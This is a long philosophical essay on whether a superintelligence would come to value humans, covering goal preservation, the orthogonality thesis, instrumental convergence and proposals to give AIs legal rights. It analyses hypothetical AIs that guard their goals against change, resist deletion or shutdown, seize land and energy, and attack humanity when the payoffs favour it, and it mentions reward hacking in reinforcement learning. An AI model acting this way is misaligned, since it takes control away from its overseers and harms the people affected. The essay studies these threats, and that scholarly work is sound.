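Tyre's evidence from humans is thin. He bases his guess about sociopaths on a vague memory of a sociopath's memoir. He also reports that asexual people at his workshops don't want a sex drive, while people with a strong one don't want to lose it. But on his worksheet he asked them to choose between a button that would make everyone in the world asexual and one that would make everyone bisexual, not whether they would change their own sex drive.

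The principle doesn't depend on surveys, though. An agent that chooses between futures by what it wants now will usually prefer one in which its later self wants the same things, because that later self will help bring them about. People do sometimes take drugs to change what they want. A smoker may take one to get rid of his craving, for example, because he wants to live longer or save money. One of his goals is then removing another, as Tyre would expect.

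### Asking the paperclip maximiser to stop

Suppose someone asks the paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips and look after people instead. No thought is closed to it. It understands the proposal, pictures a world of flourishing people more vividly than any human could, and agrees that a human would have every reason to prefer that world. But, as Dung pointed out, it judges any change of goal by the goal it has now. Say it expects 10³⁰ paperclips if it carries on and 10¹² if it switches, since people need a few. If every paperclip lasts equally long, carrying on is better by a factor of

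10³⁰ ÷ 10¹² = 10¹⁸

so it refuses.

A better argument about human happiness wouldn't help, because it would only teach the maximiser more about something its goal doesn't include. The maximiser will take up new goals, such as learning chemistry or diplomacy, if they lead to more paperclips, and drop them when they no longer do. Tyre concludes that trying to persuade it is futile, even though it can follow any argument, because its goal gives it a reason to keep that goal.

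Critical rationalists tend to think such a mind is impossible. Tyre replies with their own premise that a universal computer can run any program, and asks what would stop it from running this one. Deutsch could answer that no program with a fixed goal would be creative, but this repeats his claim about crippling, which he has not supported enough. Tyre accepts that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser by accident. He uses the example to show that an agent can be open to every argument and still find our arguments useless.

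### Criticism that appeals to truth

Tyre's account doesn't fit the way people criticise beliefs. A woman who opens the cupboard and sees no flour stops believing she has some, even if she badly wants to bake. She doesn't first check whether the new belief would serve her goals. If moral claims are true or false, perhaps a reasoner could drop "paperclips matter most" in the same way, because it saw that this was false.

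The comparison works only if a goal is like a belief, and the word "idea" covers both beliefs and desires, which Hume distinguished. A map can be wrong about where Leeds is, but an itinerary that ends in Leeds makes no claim that could be wrong. If the maximiser's goal includes the claim that paperclips are worth making, it may discover that this is false. But if the goal only directs its actions, there is no claim to refute. The maximiser could believe, correctly, that people matter and paperclips don't, and still go on making paperclips.

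The same distinction applies to the empathy pill. Although both groups would refuse to change, they may not be equally right. Someone with empathy may understand something about other people's pain that a sociopath misses. But for anyone at the sociopath's mercy, whether he will change matters more than whether he is mistaken.

Some agents want their goals to be correct. Many people would give up a cherished ambition if they became convinced it was wrong, and would be glad to have found out. Deutsch seems to have this kind of agent in mind when he describes an AGI as looking for better goals. Moral arguments would strongly influence such a machine. But an agent may lack the desire for correct goals, as the paperclip maximiser does.

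### Minds with many goals

Real minds, unlike the maximiser, tend to have goals that conflict, and this is probably the best reason to hope that criticism would work. Tyre describes his own values as a mixture of compassion, pride, defiance, a sense of fairness and a feeling of debt to people who fought slavery. When someone's goals conflict, a critic can appeal to one to challenge another. For example, a friend can point out to an employer who prides himself on fairness that he underpays his cleaners. If a superintelligence came out of training with dozens of conflicting goals, some of which favoured people, an argument might strengthen those at the expense of the rest.

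Tyre expects an agent's criticism to remove conflicts until its remaining goals fit together, but which goals remain depends on what it started with. Suppose a machine cares a little about patients and a great deal about using electricity efficiently, and it notices that hospitals use power that its computers could use better. It could resolve the conflict by accepting some inefficiency or by no longer caring about patients, and because it started out caring much more about efficiency, it may well do the latter.

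People start with instincts that favour other people. Tyre lists empathy, loneliness, guilt, a sense of fairness and the wish to be liked, and traces them all to our species' particular evolution. He thinks these instincts limit which values we can reach through criticism, though they don't fix our values, since people can train themselves out of many of them. He expects that another species, bred for intelligence until it could reason about anything, would have quite different urges and would reason from those.

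Tyre's most extreme example comes from *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky about aliens whose ancestors raised their young in a common pen and ate most of them. The survivors got more food, and the tribe punished parents who tried to spare their own. The aliens' ideas of honour and friendship developed around the practice, and their word for "good" means to eat children. They know the children are conscious and scream. Tyre asks what argument would convince them that the practice is evil.

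A critical rationalist could fairly reply that Yudkowsky invented the aliens, and that real ones might stop eating their children after a few centuries of open debate. But the story shows how much human moral argument relies on the listener caring about the victim. An alien parent that felt no tenderness for the child it was eating would learn nothing new from a description of the child's pain.

Tyre admits he has almost no idea what urges training would give an AI. Systems that learn from human writing may acquire more human urges than he allows for. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether there is a natural concept of goodness, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models came to understand what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. This partly revives a view Davidad held until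 about 2012, that a machine superhuman at every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. If Davidad is right about the models, a future system could follow moral arguments extremely well, but they would change its goals only if it also cared about being good.

### Drift

Goals can also change without anyone criticising them. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to love it and keep running after the weight is gone. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might pursue knowledge as a means to making paperclips, come to value knowledge for itself, and then question why it should make paperclips. Tyre mentions this possibility but treats it as a side issue. It deserves more attention because it would give a single-minded agent a second goal by which to judge its first.

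How easily a machine's goals could drift depends on how it stores them. If they sit in a separate file, the machine can keep several copies and correct any that differ from the rest. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an error in a given bit, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the vote goes wrong only if at least two copies fail at that bit, and the chance of this is about

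3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. People have no such protection. Nobody can restore at sixty the ambitions she had at twenty.

Whatever goals today's AI systems have are spread across the same billions of numbers that hold their knowledge, so training that teaches them new facts may also change those goals. A superintelligence built this way would have no separate file of goals to copy, but it might keep an old version of itself to judge each new one, or avoid kinds of learning that put its goals at risk. An agent that cares about its goals has a strong reason to find methods like these, and a superintelligence would probably be good at finding them. Its goals are therefore most likely to drift early on, before it understands the danger or can do much about it.

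Even then, the goals would not necessarily drift towards concern for people. A maximiser that came to value knowledge for its own sake might dissect the man in the hut to learn how he works.

### What criticism would need

Criticism could persuade a superintelligence to value people only if the machine started with a goal that made arguments about people matter to it. A dislike of suffering would do, or a sense of fairness that covered humans. A wish to have correct goals would also do, provided that the correct goals favour people and the machine could recognise them. Any such goal would have to be strong enough to prevail when it conflicted with the machine's other goals.

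A machine that made its goals permanent before examining them properly would keep its early mistakes. Critical rationalists accept a version of this danger. According to a summary of their position that Tyre says they broadly endorsed, a powerful AI might get stuck on a bad idea for a while, as neurotic people do, and cause a lot of damage before abandoning it.

A machine could reason about any subject and still meet none of these conditions. Deutsch's comparison with raising a child makes them easy to overlook, because most children meet the first without anyone arranging it. When parents tell a four-year-old that she has made her brother cry, they are counting on her to care that he is upset.

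## The orthogonality thesis and the gap between moral knowledge and motive

The four-year-old stops teasing her brother because she minds that he is crying. Another child might see just as clearly that he is upset and keep teasing him. According to premise 4, a superintelligence that knew humans have moral worth would be moved to treat them accordingly. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, it could have that knowledge and not act on it, like the second child.

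### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this thesis, an agent could have more or less any final goal, whether it was brilliant or dim. A superintelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and so could a much less intelligent machine.

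The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

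The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire, but Bostrom thinks it could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose some beliefs, such as "killing is wrong", do motivate by themselves. An agent might hold such a belief but always have a stronger desire that overrides it. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the belief. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, but still steered the world towards some outcome.

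He makes a similar point about moral realism. Suppose there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them has to act on them. Grasping them might require some faculty beyond prediction and planning, and an agent without it could still plan superbly. Similarly, a colour-blind chemist can know exactly which wavelengths a red dye reflects without seeing the colour that other people see.

### Armstrong's arguments

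Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong defends it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, though he concedes that it is false taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too unwieldy to use. An agent couldn't function if it took five planets' worth of material to describe its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was. Apart from these exceptions, Armstrong argues, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

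He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that earns as much reward as possible. AIXI can't run on any real computer, but suppose it existed, wanted paperclips, and had to design a machine that could run in our world and make as many as possible. It would be strange if a designer with unlimited intelligence were bound to fail. Anyone who thinks no such machine could exist must also think that a human society couldn't build one in a million years of trying, and that no training or evolution could produce one.

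Another of Armstrong's arguments is harder to rebut. An "oracle" is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. If an oracle were connected to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to maximize paperclips, the AI could use it to find out which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, then take that option. Together they would form a superintelligence with that goal, although the oracle itself may not have it.

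A Kantian could reply that the oracle would refuse to help if it were rational enough. The builders would then need an oracle that predicts without deciding anything, as weather-forecasting programs do. Any superintelligence must contain this ability to predict, because it has to foresee the consequences of its own actions. The Kantian would have to explain why nobody could use that ability for a different goal.

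Armstrong also quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a weaker objection to the shared-reason argument, because that argument is about general reasoners and a chess computer can't think about hunger. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments don't prove the orthogonality thesis for machines that people could build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

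### Possible, likely, and what training would produce

People often confuse three claims: that a superintelligence indifferent to humans is possible, that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to humans, and that ordinary training would produce one that is. Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly for the first. Even if they are right, we learn almost nothing from it about whether the other two are true.

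The strong form of the shared-reason argument says that a superintelligence must value humans, so it is false if even one indifferent superintelligence is possible. The weak form says only that a superintelligence probably would value humans, and to refute it a critic has to show that indifference is likely. Counting possible minds won't show this, because nobody will build a superintelligence by picking a mind at random. Armstrong notes that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and goals.

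The claim about training therefore matters mostly to the weak form, which fails if ordinary training would produce an indifferent superintelligence and companies build one that way. The weak form wouldn't be shown correct if training produced a superintelligence that cared about people. The machine might care because its trainers rewarded it for caring, whereas according to the argument its regard for humans would come from its reasoning.

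### Soldiers, generals and the game of Go

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that a superintelligence would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They think a machine could escape our control only if it had more of the general intelligence that humans have. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But a generally intelligent machine could also consider whether its goal was worth reaching, so the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

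Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it can work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off, but it never thinks that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its thinking would stop there. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may realise that she should lose a battle to win the war.

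The general who gives up a battle to win the war is a good example of flexible thinking, but she is revising an instrumental goal to serve a more basic one, which the paperclip maximiser can also do.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. They had listed four ways reflection might fail to change what a machine does, and he addressed each in turn.

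1. It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can think about anything that humans can.
2. It can reflect on them but doesn't. He expects that it sometimes would, though he thinks nobody knows how often.
3. It reflects on them but never revises them. He thinks this is nearly right, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already had.
4. It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules this out, because a machine's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve.

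Häggström adds that a thought can be "accessible" in the sense that a machine can consider it, or in the sense that the machine can conclude it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to conclude that it is. He suggests that the Go machine might likewise be able to consider the thought "killing all humans has negative utility" but not accept it, if "negative utility" means winning fewer games. That is too quick, since people who say that killing is wrong aren't talking about Go. His better reply gives the phrase a fixed meaning, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine would then agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but this wouldn't motivate it to avoid doing so.

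The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came up. He later admitted that this is somewhat circular. There may be no such thing as a stable goal of making paperclips if moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them and act on them. He calls this combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts it but doesn't rule it out.

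Armstrong pointed out that there are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. A machine's goals might shift as it thinks and finally settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any set of goals is stable, while on the Tall Order only one is. If a few sets are stable, equally intelligent machines that start with different goals could settle on different ones, so designers would have to give theirs starting goals that lead to the right set.

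Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply by asking whether a superintelligence with no motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But the paperclip maximiser has a single, non-moral motive, which is to make paperclips.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

Some people think that cleverness and decency tend to go together in humans. In a summary of his article, Dung mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who fled were Jewish and needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Armstrong gives counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis.

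The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more careful version of the idea in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning what the world is like and learning to respond to what matters ethically. Engineers could presumably remove ethics that they had added to a finished intelligence, but if ethics and intelligence develop together, a machine without ethics might be bad at other things too.

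Railton draws on studies of how infants learn. By nine months, babies can work out what someone is trying to do. Later they learn that other people can have different desires from their own and can hold false beliefs. To predict what people will do, a child has to represent their minds as they are, not as copies of her own. Foraging animals similarly learn maps of their surroundings that aren't centred on themselves. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harms someone for no good reason.

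He also thinks that intelligence depends on cooperation. A manipulative person can do well by exploiting people who share what they know, but a community of manipulative people would learn much less. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely sooner if they pooled their data than if each withheld its data to gain an advantage over the others.

This makes it quite plausible that a superintelligence would understand people very well. But a squirrel that knows where another has buried its nuts has no reason, from that knowledge alone, to leave them there. Railton says an artificial system could simulate other people's states without sharing their feelings, if it could also "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals. Premise 4 requires a superintelligence to give our goals that weight, and predicting people accurately wouldn't make it do so. The point about cooperation is stronger,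 but thousands of copies of a superintelligence could pool their data with one another and ignore us.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies to Railton and to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning, so he grants that a superintelligence might be the best moral thinker there has ever been. He argues that refuting the thesis requires showing that a mind can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. Railton comes closer to showing this than Dung allows. He offers the hypothesis, with suggestive evidence, that no mind could learn from others without giving some weight to what they want. But he doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral.

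A critic might object that people revise even their final goals. Dung suggests that people and AI systems may differ in this respect, or that a machine's final goal may be more like a human's need for oxygen, which nobody revises. The oxygen comparison isn't perfect, since the Oxford martyrs overcame a fear of fire that was nearly as basic.

Current training methods give Dung some support. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever raises its score. Engineers choose how to score the program, and they can train it to excel by almost any measure, as long as it earns points often enough. If they choose badly, the program still pursues the points. Some programs have learned to collect points in video games by going in circles indefinitely, and more training would only make them better at it.

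So this kind of training doesn't by itself correct a pointless goal. But a program can go round in circles without understanding anything about people. Dung leaves open whether many different ways of scoring could produce a system that solves complex problems in the real world. If only a few could, those systems might have similar goals, which might include some concern for people. This possibility is probably the best remaining hope for the weak form of the argument.

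### The landlord who doesn't care

Suppose a landlord knows that his tenant's boiler leaks carbon monoxide. He agrees that he ought to repair it and can explain why better than most people. But he feels no inclination to do so and no guilt about leaving it broken. Philosophers disagree about how to describe him.

Externalists accept that he believes what he says, and think he only lacks a desire that most people have. Internalists reject his claim to believe it. Perhaps he uses "ought" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean only that other people would say he ought to. Or perhaps he has never fully understood what the word means.

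The discovery route relies on internalism to get from moral knowledge to action, but Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism. Internalists are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and we can't predict from that how a given mind will behave. If we decide that nobody counts as a friend unless she would help us move house, that doesn't make anyone more likely to help. If a superintelligence says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

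A superintelligence could know exactly which acts humans call wrong, and predict what we would say about new ones, without making any moral judgement of its own. If premise 3 requires only this kind of knowledge, it is easy to accept, but the knowledge needn't move the machine to do anything. If premise 3 requires a sincere judgement that includes a motive, premise 4 becomes true more or less by definition, but intelligence no longer guarantees premise 3.

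A moral realist could answer that such a machine would be missing a truth, and that a superintelligence wouldn't miss one so important. That may be right, but the machine would already know everything it needed to predict, persuade and outwit people, and missing the truth wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips it made.

### Psychopaths and broken rules

Psychologists have looked for real people like the landlord among psychopaths, who tend to lack empathy and remorse. One test uses a distinction that children can make by age three. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it.

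The philosopher Neil Levy reviews this research in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013). According to Levy, the psychologist James Blair found in 1995 that a small group of psychopathic prisoners failed to draw the distinction. Oddly, they said that nearly everything on the list was wrong even if it was allowed, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of convention. Blair suspected that they were trying to seem reformed in the hope of early release.

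Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) designed a version that removed this incentive. They told prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules and asked them to say which, so the prisoners could no longer look good by calling everything wrong. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that psychopaths' moral knowledge was intact.

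Levy thinks this conclusion goes too far. Blair had asked the prisoners what they thought, while the new test in effect asked them what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning any of them. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, which makes sense if they were picking up a pattern in how others talk. However, prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as a lack of empathy, did worse.

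Other studies are also mixed. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, researchers gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do harm for a greater good, but they didn't differ in what they called acceptable. This looks like a gap between judgement and motive, although the students were only describing what they would do. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of American adults which suggests that psychopathy affects people's personal standards as well as their understanding of society's standards.

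Externalists can say that at least some psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care, while internalists can draw on Levy to reply that these people know only what others call wrong. The difference matters little to a potential victim. Levy's reading may even be more worrying, because if intelligence helps people match others' moral verdicts without sharing them, a superintelligence could match them perfectly.

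Railton is more hopeful. He points out that psychopaths also tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing what will go badly for themselves. This could mean that responding to ethics and reasoning well depend on each other. But whatever causes psychopathy may instead damage several parts of a human mind at once, and a machine could lack concern for others and still plan well. Railton also grants that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time.

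### How ethics professors behave

Studying ethics professors comes close to testing how moral reasoning affects ordinary people. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors in five American states and got replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check some answers against direct evidence of behavior.

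The ethicists had somewhat stricter views on some issues, but they didn't behave significantly better on any. The answers about meat are the most striking. A 2009 post on Schwitzgebel's blog, *do ethicists eat less meat*, gives the figures for what respondents had eaten.

| | Said regularly eating mammals is morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
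| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating mammals is bad, but only 8 points less likely to have just eaten mammal meat. That 8-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Schwitzgebel and Rust had described several possible effects of moral reflection. It might help people discover moral truths and act on them, which they call the booster view. It might change nothing, or mainly help people justify what they were going to do anyway. Or it might lead to real discoveries that don't affect conduct. The figures on meat best fit this last view, which is the one that should worry a defender of premise 4. The other results are mixed. Ethicists' opinions and conduct matched better than other people's on voting, but worse on charity. In earlier studies, ethics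 books went missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books, but environmental ethicists left less litter at conferences.

Most internalists allow that other desires can outweigh a moral motive, so they can fairly reply that an ethicist may feel guilty about ordering steak and order it anyway. A superintelligence would not feel hunger, as defenders of the shared-reason argument can point out, but it would have goals of its own. A moral motive too weak to change what someone eats for dinner would do little to restrain a machine whose goals required the planet's atoms. AI systems can also act against judgements they state.

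This evidence is limited, though, because all the professors behaved decently enough to hold a job and answer a survey, and the ethicists may differ from the rest only in how much moral philosophy they have read. The study suggests that extra moral reasoning does little to improve the conduct of people who already care about others to some extent, but it can't show what reasoning would do for a mind that started out caring about nobody.

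### When changing its own goal pays

An agent usually protects its final goal, but Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might already want to become one motivated by compassion. It might drop part of a complicated goal if that part took too much space to store and would hardly ever matter. Or it might change its goal so that others would trust it.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that changes its goal to gain trust. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it could do so safely. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easy to read so that they can check the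 change.

Some invented numbers show why this could pay. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of survival if it keeps its old goal and a 90% chance if it changes, and that with the new goal it would make half as many paperclips. If it could have made N paperclips, it expects

0.1 × N = 0.1N if it keeps its goal

0.9 × N/2 = 0.45N if it changes

so by its old goal, it does four and a half times better by changing. If it becomes a superintelligence later, it will really care about the programmers, because the change was real.

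Miller and colleagues use cases like this to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in every environment. In the weak version, each such combination is possible in at least one environment. The story is a counterexample to the strong version, because a machine clever enough to see the advantage wouldn't keep its original goal among those programmers. It doesn't contradict the weak version, which is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must value humans.

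The machine in the story also came to value its programmers because they could turn it off. It would have valued any being that could do so, whether or not that being was a general reasoner. Miller and colleagues accept the full orthogonality thesis for an agent so powerful that it needn't worry about how others treat it. The visitor from another star has that much power over the man in the hut, who is asleep and couldn't stop it if he woke.

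## Whether a superintelligence would gain from treating humans well

If a superintelligence doesn't value humans for their own sake, it will spare them only if that serves some other goal. People rely on motives like this every day. A traveller who buys dinner in a strange town trusts the cook to want her money, whether or not he cares about her. Perhaps humans could live safely alongside a superintelligence if it, too, had something to gain from treating them well.

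### Partners and rivals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom extended the idea to intelligent agents in general. A machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay can't count them after someone switches it off, and it will finish sooner with more electricity and better sensors. It therefore has reason to protect itself and gather resources, though neither is part of its final goal.

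It doesn't follow that the machine would try to take over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little unless we know what an agent wants. Tarsney adds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and a superintelligence might be one. Would-be bank robbers usually have to worry about the police, and many would feel guilty, but a superintelligence that didn't care about humans might have neither reason to hold back.

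Many of a superintelligence's reasons to deal with humans, and many of its reasons to get rid of them, come from their ability to reason generally. Unlike cattle, humans can sign contracts and repair unfamiliar machines, but they might also work out how to cut off its power supply or build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Humans also own the land, power stations and chip factories that it would want. So the ability that, according to the shared-reason argument, protects people could make them more dangerous to a superintelligence than cattle are.

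Even rivals may prefer to bargain. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes two superintelligences with different goals that meet in the middle of a galaxy. A war would use up resources, leave the winner open to attack by others and perhaps provoke the loser into wrecking everything. Both could also predict who would win, so fighting would have little point. A similar deal might not help humans much, because a settlement based on who would win a war gives very little to a side that would certainly lose.

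### Bread and chips

Humans might have something to sell even if a superintelligence were better than they are at every job. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 loaves of bread in an hour, and a human can make 1 chip or 1 loaf. Each loaf the AI bakes costs it 10 chips that it could have made instead, while a loaf costs the human only 1 chip. If the human bakes and sells her bread for 5 chips a loaf, then for each loaf

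the AI gains 10 − 5 = 5 chips

the human gains 5 − 1 = 4 chips

Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in bread because she gives up less to make it than the AI does. Making bread can stand for any job the AI needs done. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It might offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for looking after its servers, so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

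So far the example leaves out what it takes to keep the human alive. Suppose she bakes for eight hours a day. Even if she sells each loaf for barely more than 1 chip, the AI saves at most 9 chips a loaf, or 72 a day. Now suppose that solar panels on the fields that feed her would run the AI's machinery for one extra hour a day. If it takes the fields and lets her starve,

1,000 chips gained − 72 chips lost = 928 chips a day

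The stronger party gains more by taking her fields than by trading with her, unless the fields could run the machinery for less than about four minutes a day. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties who each keep what they own can gain by trading, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking everything.

The AI would also lose something by seizing the fields, since people would fight back. But if it lost 92,800 chips, it would make up the loss in 100 days. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but they ate crops grown on land that farmers could use for something else, and most farmers stopped keeping them.

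Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. They expect an AI short of energy to seize the world's power supply, because humans need energy too. An AI short of computer chips might prefer to hire people, who can live without chips. Salib and Goldstein add that a very powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That is possible, but a chip shortage might not last either, because the AI can build more factories, which need land and energy. If its goal has no upper limit, as with primes or paperclips, it will also use any energy a new reactor supplies.

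A superintelligence that could work in space would need the Earth much less. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so such a machine would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. But it would presumably need the Earth's resources to become able to work in space. And a machine that gained nothing from people would still have no reason to give up even a little for them.

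### Making peace pay

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make cooperation more attractive. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Since governments would back the owner, the AI might conclude that it had to disable humanity as a whole. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with invented payoffs.

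| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, they get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then buy computing power with its own earnings, and a court could enforce each small deal. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter an AI from attacking, because it already expects its owner to delete it. A peace treaty wouldn't help much either, because no court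 would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

But an AI deciding whether to attack today will care about the deals still to come, and it may value distant ones less. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is less than 1, an endless series is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That isn't always true. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the last, even infinitely many are worth only 3,000. The condition may still be easy to meet if the deals are frequent. With one deal a day, the AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer peace.

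Knowing when trade will end is a bigger problem. If both sides know which deal will be the last, each has reason to attack instead of trading. That gives each a reason to attack one deal earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein assume that nobody knows the number of deals in advance, but a superintelligence might be able to predict quite well when people would stop being useful to it.

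Even in Salib and Goldstein's best case, both sides would still attack if each expected the other to. Granting the rights might help by showing that humans meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it only covers humans, and neither side could have done without the other's land and labour by building more machines.

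Salib and Goldstein's proposal is mainly for AIs within a wide range around human ability. If an AI could win a war while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade, they write, "We are dead either way." They argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, since it would need to win before people could destroy the things it wanted. They would also deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and might forbid them to buy weapons. These restrictions would help keep AIs dependent on peace, but a superintelligence might evade them.

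Their example of a war shows how much depends on the balance of power. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40%, so both gain if they make peace and share out the 20% that the war would have destroyed. Now suppose a superintelligence would win 99.9% of the time and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. It can expect

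0.999 × 99% ≈ 98.9%

so it would make peace only if humans accepted about 1.1% or less. That might still be enough for everyone to live well. But if the machine could make victory certain and war harmless to its own interests, it would have no reason to offer anything.

We also couldn't infer from contract rights how much either side values the other. Companies already have these rights, and few people think a company matters for its own sake.

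### Humans as objects of study

A superintelligence that already had all the goods it wanted might still find people informative. Schmidhuber proposed giving an AI the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it observed, and expected human science and art to fascinate it. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky objected to Schmidhuber in 2009 that the AI could instead build devices that generated complicated patterns from a short code and then revealed the code. These devices could supply new patterns and their simple explanations perhaps millions of times a second, so the AI would not need people.

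That is a good reply to Schmidhuber's proposal, but a superintelligence might have a more practical interest in humans. It might expect to meet other evolved species and want to know how such minds think, and humans would be the best evidence on Earth.

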